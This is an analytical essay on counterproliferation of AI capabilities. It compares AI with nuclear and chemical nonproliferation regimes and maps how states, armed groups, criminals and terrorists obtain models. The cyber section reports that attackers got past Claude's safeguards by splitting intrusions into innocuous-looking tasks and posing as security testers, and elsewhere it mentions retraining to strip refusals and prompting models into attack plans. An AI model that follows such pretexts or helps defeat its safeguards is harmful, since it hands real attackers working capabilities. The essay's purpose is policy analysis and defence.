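# Counterproliferation of AI capabilities, and how it differs from nuclear and chemical nonproliferation

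## What counterproliferation means and where it comes from

Counterproliferation is the effort to keep dangerous capabilities from hostile states, armed groups, criminals and terrorists, and to disrupt or defend against those who get them anyway. The word comes from American defence policy of the early 1990s, where it referred to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the missiles that carry them. In the 2020s researchers and officials began to use it for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because they worried that the most capable AI models could help such actors break into computer systems or develop weapons.

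Nonproliferation, the older and more familiar term, means preventing the spread of a weapon or capability, mainly through treaties, inspections and export controls. In its narrow, military sense, counterproliferation means disrupting and defending against acquisition that prevention has not stopped. In the wide sense that has developed around AI, it covers all measures against the spread of a capability to an actor of concern, meaning any state, group or person from whom a government or company tries to keep it. People easily confuse the two senses, partly because official documents never fully separated them.

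### The 1993 initiative

Les Aspin, Bill Clinton's first Secretary of Defense, launched the Defense Counterproliferation Initiative on 7 December 1993 in a speech to the National Academy of Sciences. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, reproduces the text in its *Counterproliferation Initiative* (1993). Aspin thought the Cold War approach had worked: the United States had deterred the Soviet Union, negotiated limits on arsenals, persuaded most other countries not to build nuclear weapons, and denied materials and know-how to those that tried. He gave two reasons that approach would no longer be enough.

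The break-up of the Soviet Union left nuclear weapons in four states instead of one. Material could leak onto a black market, weapons experts might sell their services, and Moscow had lost much of its influence over client states such as North Korea. Technology was also spreading. Growing trade made illicit purchases harder to detect, and many states were developing what they needed at home and no longer had to import it. Aspin observed that American designers had produced most of the country's thermonuclear weapons in the 1960s on "super computers" no more powerful than a 1993 laptop. A country several decades behind could therefore still be a nuclear threat.

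His remedy was to expand the existing policy. "We are adding the task of protection to the task of prevention," he said. The initiative had five elements: a new mission from the president, purchases of different equipment (such as munitions that reach underground bunkers and defences against short-range missiles), plans for fighting an enemy that has weapons of mass destruction, better intelligence, and work with allies. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that American forces were to track these weapons around the globe and, if fighting broke out, destroy them before an adversary could use them. *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* (1995), a paper from the Pentagon's National Defense University, described the change as adding "a military dimension" to the fight against proliferation.

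Aspin also argued that protection would help prevention. Nonproliferation keeps weapons expensive to acquire, and good defences make them less valuable to their owners, so governments have less reason to start a weapons programme. Defences also reassure the owner's neighbours, who then have less reason to want such weapons themselves.

In a later account, the Department of Defense gave the initiative four objectives: to prevent acquisition, roll back proliferation where it had occurred, deter use, and adapt US forces to fight opponents with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It deliberately put prevention first, as the top priority. The department asked for $165.2 million for the initiative in the 1996 budget year, on top of about $3.8 billion for related programmes, most of it for missile defence. In May 1995 the president made counterproliferation a formal mission of the regional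 military commanders. Their list of desired capabilities began with equipment to detect chemical and biological agents at long range, followed by the ability to intercept cruise missiles and to find and destroy underground targets. The initiative's new money therefore went largely to protection even though prevention was its first aim, and from then on "counterproliferation" could mean either.

### The 2002 strategy and its three pillars

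After the attacks of September 2001, the administration of George W. Bush put more emphasis on counterproliferation. The *National Strategy to Combat Weapons of Mass Destruction* was published in December 2002. It drew on a classified directive that Bush had signed that September, according to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group. The first of the strategy's three "pillars" is counterproliferation, which covers interdiction (stopping materials, technology and experts on their way to a buyer), deterrence, and defence, including pre-emptive measures in some cases. The second, nonproliferation, covers diplomacy, the treaties and supplier groups, help for former Soviet states in securing their stocks, export controls and sanctions. The third, consequence management, is the response once someone has used such a weapon.

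The clearest official definitions are in the glossary of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine for Combating Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), which turned the strategy into instructions for military commanders. The glossary defines nonproliferation as actions "taken to prevent the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction", such as diplomacy, arms control and export controls. It defines counterproliferation as actions to "defeat the threat and/or use" of such weapons against the country, its forces and its friends. The two categories overlap, because the publication also treats actions to "prevent proliferation, stop or roll back current WMD programs" as counterproliferation and allows commanders to take them before an adversary has a weapon.

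The doctrine also breaks a weapons programme into stages: the decision to start, the building of facilities and expertise, production, turning the product into a weapon, deployment and use. Each stage offers a chance to intervene. But an adversary can skip stages by buying what it would otherwise have to develop, and in the extreme case can be ready at once by buying a finished weapon.

Whether the shift of emphasis was justified depends on how well prevention had worked. Ellis (2003), then at the National Defense University, argued in *The Best Defense* that it had worked badly. He noted that Clinton's security strategy had discussed arms control and nonproliferation at length but given the counterproliferation initiative one short paragraph. He argued that the treaties had slowed determined states without stopping them, citing Iraq, North Korea and the six nuclear devices that South Africa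 built. Two of these examples are weaker than they look. South Africa joined the nuclear treaty only in 1991, after it had dismantled its devices, so it is hardly an example of a member cheating. The Iraqi stockpiles that seemed so likely to exist when he wrote, in the spring of 2003, turned out not to.

Carl Robichaud, who leads nuclear grantmaking at Longview Philanthropy, takes a more favourable view of the same history in the magazine Asterisk. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, and after 1974 only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa acquired them. Robichaud thinks most governments that could have built a bomb decided against it because treaties, controls, alliances and a growing norm made a bomb harder to pursue and less appealing. The record probably supports Robichaud on the number of nuclear states, and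 Ellis on the few states that were determined to succeed.

Meanwhile, the terms became looser. The Defense Department began to speak of "combating" and then "countering" weapons of mass destruction (WMD), while other US agencies used "counterproliferation" for work that officials of the 1990s would have called nonproliferation. Fischer (2014), in *Counterproliferation*, a guide for students of intelligence, calls it "a nebulous term". She quotes the aim of the National Counterproliferation Center, a US intelligence body, to "eliminate or reduce the threats caused by the development and spread of WMD", which is broad enough to cover almost any policy on WMD. Sources even disagree about how to classify sanctions. The 2002 strategy puts them under nonproliferation, whereas Robichaud calls them Washington's favoured counterproliferation tool.

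### How the nuclear regime works

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It rests on an unequal bargain. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) agree not to help anyone else obtain one, and promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, they keep the right to use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and can expect help with it. The promise to disarm has no deadline, and members without nuclear weapons have long objected to this. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

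Checking falls to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, through what the treaty calls safeguards. IAEA safeguards are mostly bookkeeping. A state declares what uranium and plutonium it has and where. Each facility keeps accounts, and inspectors compare these with what they find: they count and weigh items, take samples for analysis, and leave seals and cameras behind between visits. The central sum is simple:

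material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

Some difference is normal because no measurement is exact, but a difference too large for measurement error needs an explanation. The agency uses a "significant quantity" as its yardstick, roughly the amount from which a state could make a first bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium. The method suits nuclear weapons because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make, come from only a few kinds of plant, and can be measured by inspectors.

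Inspectors can learn little from such accounts about material that a state has never declared. According to Robichaud, the agency found in the 1990s that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a hidden weapons programme. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. It binds only the states that accept it, about 140 when he wrote.

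The Nuclear Suppliers Group deals with exports. In 1974 India tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive, and the main exporting countries saw that civilian nuclear trade could help a country build a bomb. They drew up a "trigger list" of items whose sale requires IAEA safeguards in the buying country, and began to meet as the London Club, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines are voluntary, and each of the 48 members writes them into its own law and decides on its own licences.

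### How the chemical regime works

Chemical weapons posed a different problem because ordinary industry makes and uses millions of tonnes of toxic chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, therefore defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose. It forbids its members to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, which include any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one) "except when intended for a purpose not prohibited" by the convention, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's wording. A waterworks can legally use chlorine, for example, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if someone intends to poison people with it. The definition also covers chemicals invented after the treaty was drafted.

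Inspectors cannot easily check what a chemical is intended for, so the convention adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to guide inspections. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little use except as weapons, such as the nerve agent sarin. A member may keep no more than one tonne of these in total, for research, medicine or protection. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and have some commercial uses, usually on a small scale. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The schedules determine how much a company has to report and how often it can expect inspections, but the ban also applies to chemicals that are not listed.

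Companies that handle more than certain amounts of a chemical report this to their own government, which passes the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. OPCW inspectors visit plants to check that the declarations are right and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. A member that suspects another of a violation can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on the other's territory, though no member has ever done so. The OPCW also monitored the destruction of declared stockpiles, and the United States finished destroying the last of them in 2023.

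The Australia Group is an informal club of 42 countries and the European Union that operates outside the convention. It began in 1985, after Iraq had bought ingredients for its chemical weapons from foreign companies, many of them Western. Its members agree on common lists of precursors, equipment and biological agents for which exporters need a licence. A member that refuses a sale tells the others, to keep the buyer from getting the same goods from another member.

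The results are hard to judge. Ellis cites a 1999 US intelligence estimate that at least 16 states had secret chemical weapons programmes despite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Australia Group, though US intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes soon afterwards. He also argues, independently of that estimate, that many chemical agents rely on technology at least 80 years old, so almost any country that wants them could make them.

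Because treaties bind states, both regimes leave a gap when groups rather than governments seek weapons. The 2002 strategy mentioned making proliferation a crime under every country's own law, and in 2004 UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required states to do so.

### Five ways to obtain an AI capability

The AI models at issue here are very large mathematical functions whose capabilities depend on their weights, the numbers set during training. Developers start with random weights. They feed the model text, have it predict the next token (a word or part of one), measure the error, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over trillions of tokens, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In a further round of training, the model practises tasks such as programming and learns to follow instructions. At this stage developers also train it to refuse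 harmful requests, and they add filters and monitoring around it. These measures are called model safeguards and are unrelated to IAEA safeguards.

Specialists measure the computing power, or compute, that all this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), single sums on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb for the main round of training is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

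Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the model takes only about two operations per weight for each token, so a thousand-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or one thirty-billionth of the training computation. Anyone who obtains a trained model therefore avoids nearly all of the computation.

A model's skill at finding software flaws comes largely from its general skill at programming, and engineers can use it to repair flaws just as intruders can use it to exploit them. Developers don't build dangerous abilities like this into a model as separate parts that someone could later remove and lock away.

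An actor of concern can come by such a capability in five ways.

**Training a model** corresponds to the home-grown weapons programmes that worried Aspin, and an actor that succeeds no longer depends on anyone else. Training takes advanced chips, electricity, data and experienced engineers. The leading models of 2023 already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Robichaud.

A thief can steal an AI model by copying its weights, which are stored as a computer file. The original stays in place, so the owner may not notice, whereas a missing canister of plutonium shows up as a shortfall in inventory records. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than for training. The stolen copy runs without the filters and monitoring on the owner's servers, and further training can remove the model's refusals.

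Some developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to download. Anyone who downloads one of these open-weight models gets everything a thief would get, without breaking in. The developer cannot recall the copies.

Most of the leading AI models stay on the servers of the developer or a partner, and customers send requests over a network without ever holding the weights. *Using AI for Weapons Development* (Schneier, 2026) draws attention to a case from a misuse report by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. According to the report, a cell in northern Yemen with three rocket and missile programmes had used Claude in place of human software engineers. *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles* (Trevithick, 2026) presents the report as a sign of what is to come, with hostile actors exploiting commercial services despite their model safeguards.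 The report does show such exploitation, but it also shows an advantage of hosting, since Anthropic could discover the cell only because the work passed through its own service. The details come from the company alone, and neither article establishes how much faster the cell worked than it would have without the model.

In distillation, an actor sends many questions to a hosted model and trains its own model on the answers. The new model gains part of the original's ability for much less than the original cost. The actor starts as a customer but then has its own weights, which no provider can switch off.

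Only the first of these routes resembles the long process from decision to deployment described in the military doctrine. In the others, the actor starts near the end of that process, as the buyer of a finished weapon would, which leaves less time for anyone to notice and intervene.

### How the word reached AI

Diplomats at first discussed the spread of AI as a weapons issue. In 2019, a UN expert group adopted guiding principles on autonomous weapons that mention the danger that terrorists might acquire such weapons. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, covers AI in the part of its yearbook on non-proliferation, arms control and disarmament. It notes that policy efforts on military AI long focused on autonomous weapons before attention widened from 2023.

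*Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence*, published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, announced a research project on 18 August 2025. In UNIDIR's view, earlier debate had reduced the problem to armed groups acquiring autonomous weapons. The project's first phase, for 2025 and 2026, maps how malicious non-state actors could get access to AI. Because the factors that make a technology easy to spread differ from one kind to another, this phase has two case studies: commercial drones converted for combat, and malicious uses of large language models, particularly open-source ones. The second phase, planned for 2026, examines how well existing nonproliferation and arms control arrangements would work for AI and what governments, international bodies and industry should do.

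UNIDIR describes the purpose of this work as supporting "counter-proliferation efforts for AI". It plans to examine measures including export controls, exchanges of information between states, and law enforcement. The American definitions of 2004 place export controls under nonproliferation, and nothing in the announcement resembles destroying an enemy's arsenal or defending troops against it, so UNIDIR is using the word in its wide sense. That use has some justification for AI, where prevention and response overlap more than they do with warheads. A company that watches for misuse and closes an account, for example, both prevents further access and disrupts an operation. The drawback is that readers must check each time whether an author who calls for counterproliferation means a licence requirement or a military operation.

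UNIDIR's scope is narrower than that of American policy, which targets rival states as well as terrorists. Much of that policy reached AI through trade law. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, traces US controls on commercial goods with military uses to nonproliferation thinking that was originally about weapons exports. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict these dual-use goods, while the State Department licenses weapons exports and the Treasury runs sanctions. Cremean finds that the nonproliferation model is often impractical for products whose sale also brings substantial benefits. Others compare AI directly to nuclear weapons. TAG24's *CIA Director John Ratcliffe describes advanced AI as "digital nuclear weapons"* reports that Ratcliffe used the phrase in mid-2026 for the most advanced models. Many specialists dispute the comparison.

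### The company as the controlling party

In the nuclear and chemical regimes, private companies do much of the daily work. They keep the accounts, file the declarations and apply for the licences because a state has signed a treaty and passed a law. With AI, the company itself often decides. The table shows who can refuse on each of the five routes.

| Route | What the actor needs | What the actor ends up with | Who can refuse or stop it |
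|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Many advanced chips, data, skilled staff | Its own weights | Chip makers, cloud companies and the governments that license exports |
| Steal | A way into the developer's systems, chips to run the model | A copy of the weights | The developer, through its security |
| Download | Chips to run the model | A copy of the weights | The developer, until it publishes |
| Use a hosted model | An account | Answers, but no weights | The provider, at every request |
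| Distil | An account, chips to train a model | Its own weights, with part of the ability | The provider, while the questions are coming in |

A developer chooses whether to publish a model's weights, how well to guard them, whom to accept as a customer and which requests to refuse. Governments have begun to override some of these choices. TAG24 describes US limits on access to the newest models in June 2026, but Anthropic and OpenAI had to implement them on their own services.

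This arrangement is faster, since a provider can close an account the same day, while a supplier group may need years to agree on a change to its lists. But a provider earns money from the customers it would have to turn away. It sees what users type but often knows little about who they are, because it has no intelligence service and relies on governments to share what they know. It also controls access only to its own servers, so a user whose account it closes can try a competitor or download an open-weight model.

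## Deciding which capabilities to keep from which actors

Governments and companies cannot keep every AI capability from everyone, so they have to decide which actors matter most, what each could do with AI that it cannot do already, and how it would get the capability. Nuclear planners had an easier choice because few actors can use a bomb, and nearly all of them are states. Almost anyone can use an AI model, and most uses are harmless.

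### Two problems with one name

"AI proliferation" can mean the spread of AI itself, as when a rival state trains a model as good as the best American ones or a gang downloads one. It can also mean the use of AI to spread older weapons, as when someone asks a model for help with a nerve agent. A government has to withhold chips, weights or whole models to slow the spread of AI, but a provider need only withhold certain answers to stop a model from helping with a nerve agent, and the user can keep the model for everything else.

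AI help with an older weapon doesn't remove the existing barriers to making it. A terrorist with excellent advice on bomb design still lacks highly enriched uranium, and an exporter in an Australia Group country still needs a licence to ship chemical precursors. The barriers are lower in biology. Michael O'Hanlon points out in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese specialists, that biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites that make other arms control easier. Governments have also struggled to find a way to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Cyber operations face hardly any material barrier, because the weapon is code, which a model can write. AI therefore probably adds least to the nuclear danger and most directly to the cyber one.

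People who confuse keeping AI capabilities from terrorists with keeping them from states tend to choose the wrong control. A shortage of chips will not stop a terrorist from getting a single answer, because producing one takes so little computing. Filters on answers do not affect a state that has trained its own model.

### What each actor wants and can afford

China is the rival that American policymakers worry about most. It has nuclear weapons, a large chemical industry and its own hackers, so it hardly needs a model's help with any single weapon. It would gain more from models as capable as the best American ones, which its armed forces, intelligence services and economy could all use. It can also afford to train them. Kyle Chan notes in the opening essay of the Brookings collection that American and Chinese laboratories make the vast majority of the top models and that the two countries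 have the most powerful computing clusters. All five routes are open to China, including distillation. Anthropic claims, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, that seven Chinese laboratories have used distillation on Claude. Denial can delay China or raise its costs, but it can hardly keep China from having advanced AI.

Russia, Iran and North Korea have state budgets and intelligence services but weaker AI industries, and sanctions make advanced chips harder for them to buy. They are therefore more likely to steal, download or rent a model than to train one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator whose targets and methods matched those of Russian state espionage. The operator used Claude against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in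 Europe. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the operator's malware, and rebuilt it if so. A poor state may also want a model for more ordinary purposes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) includes a fraudulent employment scheme from North Korea. Iran fights partly through allied militias, and it could pass on to them what it learns about guiding drones.

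Armed groups have fighters and weapons but few engineers. The Yemeni cell used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop guidance and control software, and its plans included a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. This was one of six conventional-weapons cases in Anthropic's report. Three of the others were in China and two in Russia, so armed groups and states already use the same service for the same kind of work.

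Other groups use models as advisers. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, describes a researcher's interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist group in north-east Nigeria. They said that since 2023 the group had used leading models to operate captured weapons, work out tactics, study failed attacks and improve its own security. "Trial and error can kill you," one former commander said. "AI gives you accuracy." The interviews are good evidence that the group used AI and thought it useful, but they cannot show how many attacks would have failed without it.

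Criminals seeking money can buy a subscription to an AI service or steal access to one. Anthropic's 2026 report covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid. In one breach, they took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. These tokens let software into an account without a password. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of the work. The attackers also stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks against other victims. Identity checks on new customers would not have caught the attackers, because a provider treats anyone using such a key as the customer who owns it.

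Some terrorist groups, such as Boko Haram, are also armed groups, but many terrorist cells have only a few members and little money. These cells can use a hosted model or download one. In November 2026, according to the same Homeland Security News Wire article, the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. This shows what the models will answer, but measuring uplift would require a comparison with plans that similar people make without AI.

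Some terrorism specialists do not expect AI to change terrorism suddenly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and that propaganda and recruitment will be among its most important uses. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* places AI in a longer history, in which terrorists used television for spectacle, the internet to build global networks and smartphones to keep their brands alive online.

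Individuals have the least money but may gain the most relative to what they could do before. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal with only basic coding skills had sold AI-generated ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. A year later, it described a lone activist who attacked European political parties through stolen keys. It also described an operation, run partly by Chinese undergraduates, that found more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in a month.

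### Cyber operations

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed public account of an AI-run attack. In mid-September 2025 the company detected an operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

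The operators built a system around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate on their own. They also claimed to work for security firms testing defences. Claude then mapped networks, looked for flaws, collected passwords and sorted stolen data, mostly without supervision. The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for flaws to exploiting them. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving approval.

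Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. This figure measures AI's share of the work, not the uplift it gave the attackers. A well-resourced state group could probably have carried out similar intrusions without AI, in which case it gained speed and scale but no new ability. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its output.

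The security blog mbgsec (2025) objected that Anthropic had published no technical data that others could use to investigate the case. This objection is serious, since Anthropic is the only source for the numbers. The blog also asked why Chinese attackers would use an American service when they had plenty of Chinese models. This is less persuasive, because the attackers may have judged Claude good enough to be worth the risk of detection. The Russian operator later seems to have made the same judgment, though that evidence comes from Anthropic too.

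GTG-1002 relied mainly on freely available hacking tools, which suggested that others could copy the method. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported the same way of working in every class of actor it investigated. The company also analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users differed from low-risk ones in orchestration, the ability to organise AI agents and tools into a working operation, and no longer in technical skill. The sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught.

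Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos. It attributes this to the extra safeguards on those models, and it may be right. But the attackers used the less powerful Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so a policy that restricted only the newest models would have stopped none of these operations.

Such a policy also works only for a limited time. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed for Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), estimates that open-weight models stay about six months behind the leading closed ones. He thinks an open-weight model could match the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, two leading hosted models, by around Christmas 2026. If he is right, restricting access to the hosted models gives defenders a few months to repair their systems.

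### Help with biological and chemical weapons

The best AI models outscore experts on some written tests of biological knowledge, but these tests don't measure whether a beginner could carry out the work in a laboratory. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites such scores when it argues that AI lowers the barriers to bioterrorism. Its example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, and it claims that a similar group with AI could do far more damage.

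*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants worked without instruction in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They used a harmless virus for five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

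Four people succeeded with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent). The usual way to compare the two groups is the risk ratio, where 1 means no difference:

risk ratio = (4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.79

With so few successes, the estimate is very imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent would succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is evidence against a very large effect, but it does not establish that AI had no effect.

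The other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the other group. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated an uplift of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

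These results are hard to extrapolate to a real attacker. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials and split the process into separate tasks, so even the few participants who succeeded had not completed a whole project. But the study used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Better-trained users might also get more out of the models. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

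The trial studied novices, and the researchers suggest that experts benefit more because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. If so, the most worrying actor may be a group with a few trained biologists or chemists who lack the skills for one particular step, because a lone beginner would fail at too many steps and a state with a weapons laboratory needs little help. Developers rely heavily on this sort of judgement when they set danger levels for their models.

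There is less evidence on chemical weapons. Casper mentions an attack in India in which people consulted models about making harmful compounds such as ricin. He takes this as a sign that models have some capability in this area, but says nobody knows how much help a determined user could get, because there is little open research.

### Autonomous weapons and automated AI research

Armed groups began using drones well before current AI models existed. The Islamic State's first successful drone attack killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq in 2016, according to War on the Rocks' *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones* (2019). In January 2018 a Syrian rebel group sent 13 homemade drones against two Russian bases, and that August someone tried to kill the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, with exploding drones. The article warns that AI could let such drones choose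 their own targets, but it does not show that any of these did. The attacks are evidence only that armed groups want drones and can build or adapt them.

More recent cases suggest how armed groups might acquire autonomy. Former Boko Haram members said AI had played an important role in teaching them to weaponise drones, though people still flew them. The Russian operator in Anthropic's 2026 report stole the complete software development kit for a drone vision system and spent days working out how it functioned. Such software, which helps a drone interpret what it sees, could spread without anyone stealing a leading AI model. A counterproliferation policy that protects only the largest AI developers would not cover it, because the relevant files may belong to a small drone manufacturer.

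Automated AI research, in which AI models design, train and test better models, is of no use to a terrorist cell, because the experiments take large numbers of chips. A rival major power has the chips and could use automated research to catch up or move ahead. Model refusals would be a poor defence, because the harmful use looks like ordinary programming and machine-learning work, so chip controls and better protection of model weights make more sense. The case for denying this capability rests on what a rival could do with it in future, whereas there are already documented cases of cyber misuse.

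### A pre-mortem of the first major attack

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and ask how it happened. Casper and several colleagues did this for AI and terrorism in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026. They examine how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. They also outline two hypothetical scenarios and end with nine predictions that they say events could prove wrong.

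Casper explained some of the reasoning in his Harvard Gazette interview. He and his colleagues count an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or if the damage exceeds $1 billion, thresholds they took from definitions in some AI laws. He expects the attack to involve an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He is less definite about timing, saying that the trends point to credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now".

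The expectation about the type of model is cautious because it rules out only closed models with good safeguards. It still matters in practice because it directs attention to the least careful suppliers, even if their models are not the most capable. Casper argues that a developer can make a closed model very secure against consistent misuse, though not perfectly so, by combining careful training, filters on requests and answers, and monitoring of users.

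This seems hard to reconcile with the Government Accountability Office's success in getting attack plans from four leading hosted products. The office may have succeeded because developers have concentrated on biological, chemical and cyber risks and paid less attention to bombings and other conventional attacks. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) calls on laboratories to treat conventional threats as similarly important. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot test of terrorist misuse that also produced poor results.

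The disagreement is partly about which harms to count. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a study of how wars outside the great powers could affect the danger, divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into three quantities:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

According to the study, AI-assisted planning is likely to raise the chance of success, but its effect on the harm per success is less certain. The same formula can also help compare ordinary attacks with rare ones. If AI raises the success rate of bombings, which are already frequent, from 30 to 36 percent, the expected harm from them rises by a fifth. AI help with a pathogen might produce no successful attack for decades and then contribute to one that kills thousands. The Belfer threshold covers the second kind of harm but would miss most of the incremental gains described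 in the Boko Haram interviews. A government worried about both kinds of harm needs separate measures for them.

### How the choice goes wrong

The table brings together the actors, capabilities and routes. Its entries are judgements based on the cases above and on what each kind of actor can usually afford.

| Actor | Capabilities it would gain most from | What it can afford | Most likely routes | Controls likely to miss it |
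|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival major power | Automated AI research, cyber operations, autonomous weapons | Large computing centres and its own AI laboratories | All five | Refusals and account closures |
| Sanctioned state | Cyber operations, autonomous weapons, missile software | Intelligence services and limited supplies of chips | Steal, download, use a hosted model, distil | Checks that trust a customer's stated identity |
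| Armed group | Drones, weapons software, tactical advice | Workshops, computers and subscriptions | Download, use a hosted model | Limits on large chip exports |
| Criminal group | Cyber operations and fraud | Subscriptions, rented servers and stolen keys | Download, use a hosted model | Rules that apply only to very large models |
| Terrorist cell | Attack planning, help with chemical or biological weapons | Subscriptions or a few computers | Download, use a hosted model | Limits on large chip exports |
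| Individual | Cyber operations, help with a missing skill | A subscription or one good computer | Download, use a hosted model | Lists of known hostile groups |

A policy that works against one actor may not work against another. Chip controls can make it harder for a rival state to train the best models, but they don't stop a terrorist, who can send questions to a hosted model without owning an advanced chip. Strict refusals may stop the terrorist, but not a rival state that trains its own model to do whatever its government asks.

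Rules based on size can fail in the same way. Brookings' 2024 commentary *The implications of the AI boom for nonstate armed actors* noted that American and European policymakers were using the amount of computing behind a model as a proxy for its risk. It pointed to WormGPT and FraudGPT, criminal tools sold on the dark web that may have been adapted from GPT-J, a small open model. FraudGPT would fall below a threshold based on computing even though it could do significant damage. Size is a better guide to which models could threaten a rival's position than to which ones a fraudster will use.

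Concentrating on states can also lead officials to overlook other dangers. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), the Combating Terrorism Center's journal, the CIA repeatedly warned senior Bush administration officials about al-Qaeda in 2001, but they were so preoccupied with states such as Iraq that they discounted the threat. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that national security specialists similarly tend to think about AI in terms of competition with China, and give less scrutiny to freely available models that small groups can use. The September 2001 attackers used neither AI nor weapons of mass destruction, so the comparison shows how officials can neglect a threat but is little evidence of how much AI would help such a group.

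A government that concentrates on terrorists can make the opposite mistake by strengthening checks on individual users while a rival state buys chips or steals model weights. It may also treat a rival such as China only as an actor of concern, when China is also a fellow supplier whose help it needs to stop terrorists. Chan warns of "safety arbitrage", in which malicious users turn to whichever American or Chinese model has the weakest restrictions.

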